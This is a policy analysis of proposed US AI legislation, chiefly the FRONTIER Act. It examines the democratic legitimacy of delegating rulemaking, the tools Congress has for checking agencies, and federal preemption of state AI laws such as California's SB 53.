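The objection from democratic legitimacy is that lawmakers who enact an empty framework consent, on voters' behalf, to rules nobody has seen. By contrast, lawmakers voting on whether to continue an emergency order can judge what an official has already done.

Under section 3(b) of the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an unelected Under Secretary would write "minimum requirements" for safety frameworks within six months and review them every year. Representatives would vote for these requirements before they are written. If the requirements turn out to be too strict or too weak, a representative can tell unhappy voters that the Under Secretary wrote them.

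This objection is stronger the more the statute leaves open. Lawmakers who let an agency set a compute threshold between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations know the limits of what they are approving. They know almost nothing about what they are approving when they require companies to meet safety standards that an agency has yet to write.

### Who decides, who gets a hearing and what can be undone

The objection combines three complaints that don't always apply together: an appointed official decides instead of an elected legislature, the public doesn't get a hearing, and the decision is hard to reverse.

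Ordinary rulemaking is less democratic than legislation in that unelected officials decide, but it may give the public a better hearing than Congress does. An agency has to answer significant comments, while Congress can add a major provision to an unrelated bill days before the vote. Rules are also easier to reverse than statutes, at least for the executive, because an agency can repeal its own rule without the House, the Senate and the president all agreeing. The repeal still requires a new rulemaking, which can take a year or more.

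Emergency orders do worse on all three. One official decides and the public has no say. The order may lapse after 45 days, but a startup that runs out of money in the meantime won't reopen. Winter and Bullock partly concede this, writing that letting agencies skip notice and comment speeds up the response but removes a route for public input.

### Would an unprepared government be less democratic?

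Winter and Bullock think legitimacy matters even more for AI than for other subjects, because powerful systems could upset the balance between the state and individual liberty. But they argue that a government without a framework will behave less democratically in a crisis. They cite a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that the US government will suddenly see what AI can do, bar private companies from building the most powerful systems and spend trillions of dollars on its own version of the Manhattan Project, perhaps from 2027 or 2028. A government with good information and lawful options would have alternatives to such a project, and the public would have time to choose among them.

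The June 2026 order against Anthropic is the best available test, and it supports the reply. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) argues that the order surprised the government itself, relied on powers that nobody had designed for AI, and gave the company no due process. Without legislation, Bullock expects officials to keep handling dangerous models case by case through the national security agencies.

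But the government had made some preparations. Less than two weeks earlier, President Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of frontier models, with the National Security Agency testing their hacking abilities. Purpose-built laws have also failed to prevent secrecy, as the 1978 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act did after September 2001.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would improve on the June letter, because congressional committees would see every order. But the Secretary could keep a provisional order from the public, so a halt as short as the one in June could begin and end without any official publication.

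The reply also works only against people who want the government to do nothing. A legislature that debated specific duties and wrote them into a statute would be prepared, and its members would have seen the rules. Winter and Bullock object that specific rules for a fast-moving technology soon go wrong. They may be right, but that is a claim about technology, and it doesn't show that delegation is more democratic.

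### How Congress can keep a hold on delegated power

The devices below differ most in what happens if Congress does nothing, which is what it usually does.

| Device | Who has to agree | If Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative veto, before 1983 | Often one house | The agency's action stands |
| Congressional Review Act | Both houses and the president, or two-thirds of each house | The rule stands |
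| Approval vote | Both houses and the president | The rule never takes effect |
| Renewal vote | Both houses and the president | The power lapses |
| Confirmation | A majority of the Senate | An acting official may fill the post |

From 1932, Congress often used the **legislative veto**, a provision in a statute that let one house, both houses or even a committee cancel an agency's action without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ended this in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), ruling by seven to two that any congressional action that changes people's legal rights has to pass both houses and go to the president. Jagdish Rai Chadha was a student who had overstayed his visa. The immigration service had suspended his deportation, but in 1975 the House canceled the suspension for him and five other people without a debate or a recorded vote.

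Justice Byron White, dissenting, noted that nearly 200 statutes contained such vetoes. Without them, he wrote, Congress would have to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and giving up control over what agencies did. Congress would face the same choice in writing an AI framework. Since *Chadha*, it has enacted hundreds more vetoes, mostly for committees, and agencies often respect them because the committees influence their budgets. But courts won't enforce them. *Chadha* also weakened the National Emergencies Act. The Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both houses, but in 1985 Congress replaced that with a resolution the president can veto.

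The Congressional Review Act of 1996 is the closest lawful substitute. Agencies must send their rules to Congress, which has about 60 working days to pass a resolution canceling a rule. Senators can't filibuster the resolution, but the president can veto it. Congress canceled only one rule in the Act's first 20 years, an OSHA standard on repetitive strain injuries in 2001, and then 16 in 2017 and 2018. Presidents seldom sign resolutions canceling their own agencies' rules, so most cancellations come soon after the presidency changes party, and the Act checks the previous administration more than the current one.

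It is also poorly suited to an extensible framework. Once Congress cancels a rule, the agency can't issue another in "substantially the same" form unless a new statute allows it. If Congress canceled a rule that lowered a compute threshold, the agency might be unable to lower it again, however much the technology had changed. The Act also doesn't cover an order against a single company, so Congress couldn't use it against an emergency order under section 8.

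An **approval vote** reverses the default, so a rule takes effect only if Congress passes it. The House has voted several times since 2011 for the REINS Act, which would require this for every major rule, but the Senate has never passed it. After *Chadha*, Congress made the president's power to reorganize agencies depend on an approval vote, but the power expired at the end of 1984 before any president had used it in that form. Approval votes have worked better for trade agreements. Under procedures dating from 1974, Congress promises to vote by a deadline without amendments, and it has approved nearly every agreement presidents have submitted that way. An AI law could require this kind of vote before a licensing system starts, while leaving test methods and reporting formats to the agency. A divided Congress could then block a licensing system the country needed, but technical updates would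 not need its approval.

A **renewal vote** comes after a power has been in use, so lawmakers can see what it does. A 2003 law banned imports from Burma but required Congress to renew the ban every year, under a procedure that made the vote easy to hold. Congress renewed the ban through 2012 and let it lapse in 2013, as Burma's military government gave way to a partly civilian one. Less than two weeks later, President Obama used emergency powers to continue the ban on Burmese jade and rubies. Like other sunset clauses, the renewal requirement limited only the power it was attached to.

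Senate confirmation lets senators question an agency's future head and extract promises, but the FRONTIER Act does not require it for the Under Secretary. The Senate does confirm the Commerce Secretary, who would issue emergency orders, but as head of the whole department. Since the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on removals, a president can also dismiss a confirmed official who keeps a promise to the Senate. Confirmation still seems worth adding because it takes little time and would give the public at least one hearing on how the office planned to use its powers.

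### Floors, ceilings and the patchwork

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. A federal law sets a floor if states may demand more than it does, and a ceiling if they may not. A framework that sets a ceiling before its own rules are written removes rules that state legislators debated and passed, before any federal rules exist to replace them.

The case for a ceiling begins with the fact that a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so one state's rule on training affects the whole country. A Lawfare commentary, written while California was considering SB 1047, argued for this reason that Congress should preempt state laws on model development. The argument is democratic as well as economic, because people in Texas can't vote for the California legislators whose rules shape the models they use.

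*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes co-sponsor Scott Peters describing the alternative to uniform standards as a "fifty-state patchwork." The cost of a patchwork depends on whether complying with the strictest rule also satisfies the others. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is shorter than California's 15 days, so a company that reports everything to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Audits may be different, because if two states each required an auditor that the other didn't accept, the company would have to pay for two audits of the same model.

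So far the state rules are mostly compatible with each other. Bullock describes the transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical. The best example of a burdensome state law is probably Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, which won a lot of support for federal preemption. But Colorado's legislature corrected the mistake itself about two years later by replacing the act with a milder law.

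A stronger reason for federal rules is that states can't regulate AI as well. According to Bullock, xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare, general description of how it manages risk, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. Illinois requires audits but gave no agency explicit power to write rules for auditors. Because the companies they audit pay them, he expects auditors to compete to cause companies the least trouble. A federal agency that licensed auditors could prevent this. These problems are a reason to write good federal rules, but not to remove state rules before the federal ones exist.

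### From the moratorium to the Great American AI Act

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) describes how senators renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause," added exceptions, cut it to five years and tied it to federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The count overstates the opposition, because some of the moratorium's supporters, including Ted Cruz, voted against it once it was clearly going to lose.

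The moratorium created no regulator and no procedure, so it didn't amount even to an empty framework. Most supporters said that Congress would write federal rules later. Bullock answers that removing state laws first would make those rules less likely, because members of Congress who want federal safety rules could no longer offer preemption in exchange for them. The Center for American Progress (2025) urged Congress to set a strong federal floor instead, including bans on the most dangerous uses of AI.

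Republicans tried again that November, through the annual defense bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. In the same order he threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order can't cancel a state law. That takes a federal statute or a regulation issued under one. SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order.

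In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a four-page plan asking it to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" on AI. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* objects that courts applying this phrase in constitutional cases weigh a law's burdens against its local benefits, while the plan mentions only the burdens. The plan would spare laws of general application, such as product liability. The article adds that AI companies defend against product liability claims by arguing that a chatbot is a service, not a product. If they win, a state left with only its general laws would have little to enforce against them.

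The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026, offered much more in return for preemption. It would have funded CAISI, let it license auditors, and required developers to publish safety frameworks. It would also have preempted for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

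No earlier federal law uses the phrase "specifically regulating," but Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does rather than how it is worded. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, the draft would almost certainly have displaced a Texas ban on developing AI that impersonates a child in sexual conversations. It might also have displaced state rules on chatbots for children, if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought it would do more harm than good, mainly because it would block laws that states might pass from 2027 to 2029.

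In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, the president of ARI, says the draft would turn the floor set by states into a federal ceiling. Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation* quotes another critic who said the draft deferred to federal frameworks that "do not yet exist." The article also reports surveys in which 56% of Obernolte's constituents and 63% of Trahan's opposed their representatives' efforts to weaken state AI laws. The surveys are poor evidence of how voters would feel about trading state laws for federal ones, because they were released by the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigned against the draft, and because asking about efforts to "weaken" laws invites opposition.

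### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose section 9 is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting, and disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors, enforce general laws, and set rules for their own purchases. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, welcomed the narrower clause in a statement on Capitol Releases.

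The word "new" is unclear and could protect obligations that already exist when the Act passes. But section 9 also says that states may not "enforce" such laws, and the summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says the clause targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Here too, the summary wouldn't bind a court.

On the sponsors' reading, state duties would end before some federal ones began, because section 9 has no start date of its own. If Congress had enacted the July text on 1 March 2027, the three state laws would have stopped applying in these areas that day, but large developers would not have had to publish a federal safety framework or hire an auditor until 1 March 2028. If licensing had been slow, the largest developers might have had until September 2030 to hire a verification organization.

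Section 9 also covers more companies than the federal duties do. Its ban on state incident reporting applies to incidents involving any "AI model," and it defines a developer as anyone who builds one. The federal duty to report covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a company lost control of a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, federal law wouldn't require a report, and a state couldn't require one through a law aimed at AI developers. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold, the federal duty would cover fewer models and the ban on state laws would stay the same.

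Unlike the June draft, section 9 has no end date. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that nothing ties the preemption to the federal duties. If a court struck down the duty to publish frameworks, for instance because it compelled companies to speak, the ban on state laws could survive with no federal rule to replace them. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence that ends the preemption in any area where a court blocks the federal rule.

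The proposals of November 2026, including Trahan's revision, drop the ceiling on state rules. Representative Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in a statement from her office, and her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

A floor still requires someone to decide which state laws are stronger. A 48-hour reporting deadline is clearly stronger than a 72-hour one, but an audit that covers different risks may be different without being stronger. A floor can also become a ceiling. Winter and Bullock note that an agency with power to regulate AI can usually preempt conflicting state laws by regulation. An appointed official would then be overriding an elected state legislature. Sponsors who want a lasting floor would have to prohibit this in the statute.

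| Proposal | State laws displaced | Federal rules in return | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Almost all AI-specific laws | None | 10 years, later 5 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Laws "specifically regulating" model development | Transparency, audits, incident reports | 3 years |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits, incident reports | The same subjects, for fewer developers | No end date |
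| Trahan's November summary | Stronger laws stay in force | Similar to the July text | Not applicable |
| SAFE AI Act announcement | Stronger laws stay in force | Safety frameworks, outside checks, incident reports | Not applicable |

### Replacing one rule with one rule

Winter and Bullock propose a one-for-one approach, in which a federal law preempts only the state rules it replaces. For example, a bill with federal transparency duties and whistleblower protections would displace the matching parts of SB 53 and leave state laws on self-driving cars alone.

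American law has mostly divided power over new technologies this way, according to Bullock. Cities regulated electricity first, and states began to take over in 1907. After courts ruled that states couldn't regulate sales across state lines, Congress gave a federal agency authority over those sales in 1935 and left household sales to the states. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, after decades of experience with them, it stopped states from regulating rates, routes and services but let them keep their laws on lost luggage and airport zoning. Supporters of early preemption can reply that AI is moving too fast for decades of trial and error, and that a bad state law may be hard to undo once companies have reorganized around it. Bullock accepts that some harmful state laws would take effect under his approach, and thinks they would strengthen the case for preempting that kind of law.

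A time limit on preemption offers a compromise. Dean Ball has proposed preempting four kinds of state law for three years in return for a federal transparency law, and Bullock thinks two years might be short enough. If Congress did nothing further, power would return to the states when the preemption expired.

The approach works only if the federal and state rules match in subject, in the companies they cover and in their start dates. Section 9 comes close on subject but fails on the other two. Drafters could fix both with a conditional rule that ends a state duty for each developer on the day the matching federal duty begins to apply to it. The drawback is that companies would have to follow state rules that might last only a year or two. But the July text would have given them a uniform national rule on the day it passed, and so a reason to want the federal duties to come late. Under the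 conditional rule, they would get uniformity only once the federal duties were in force.
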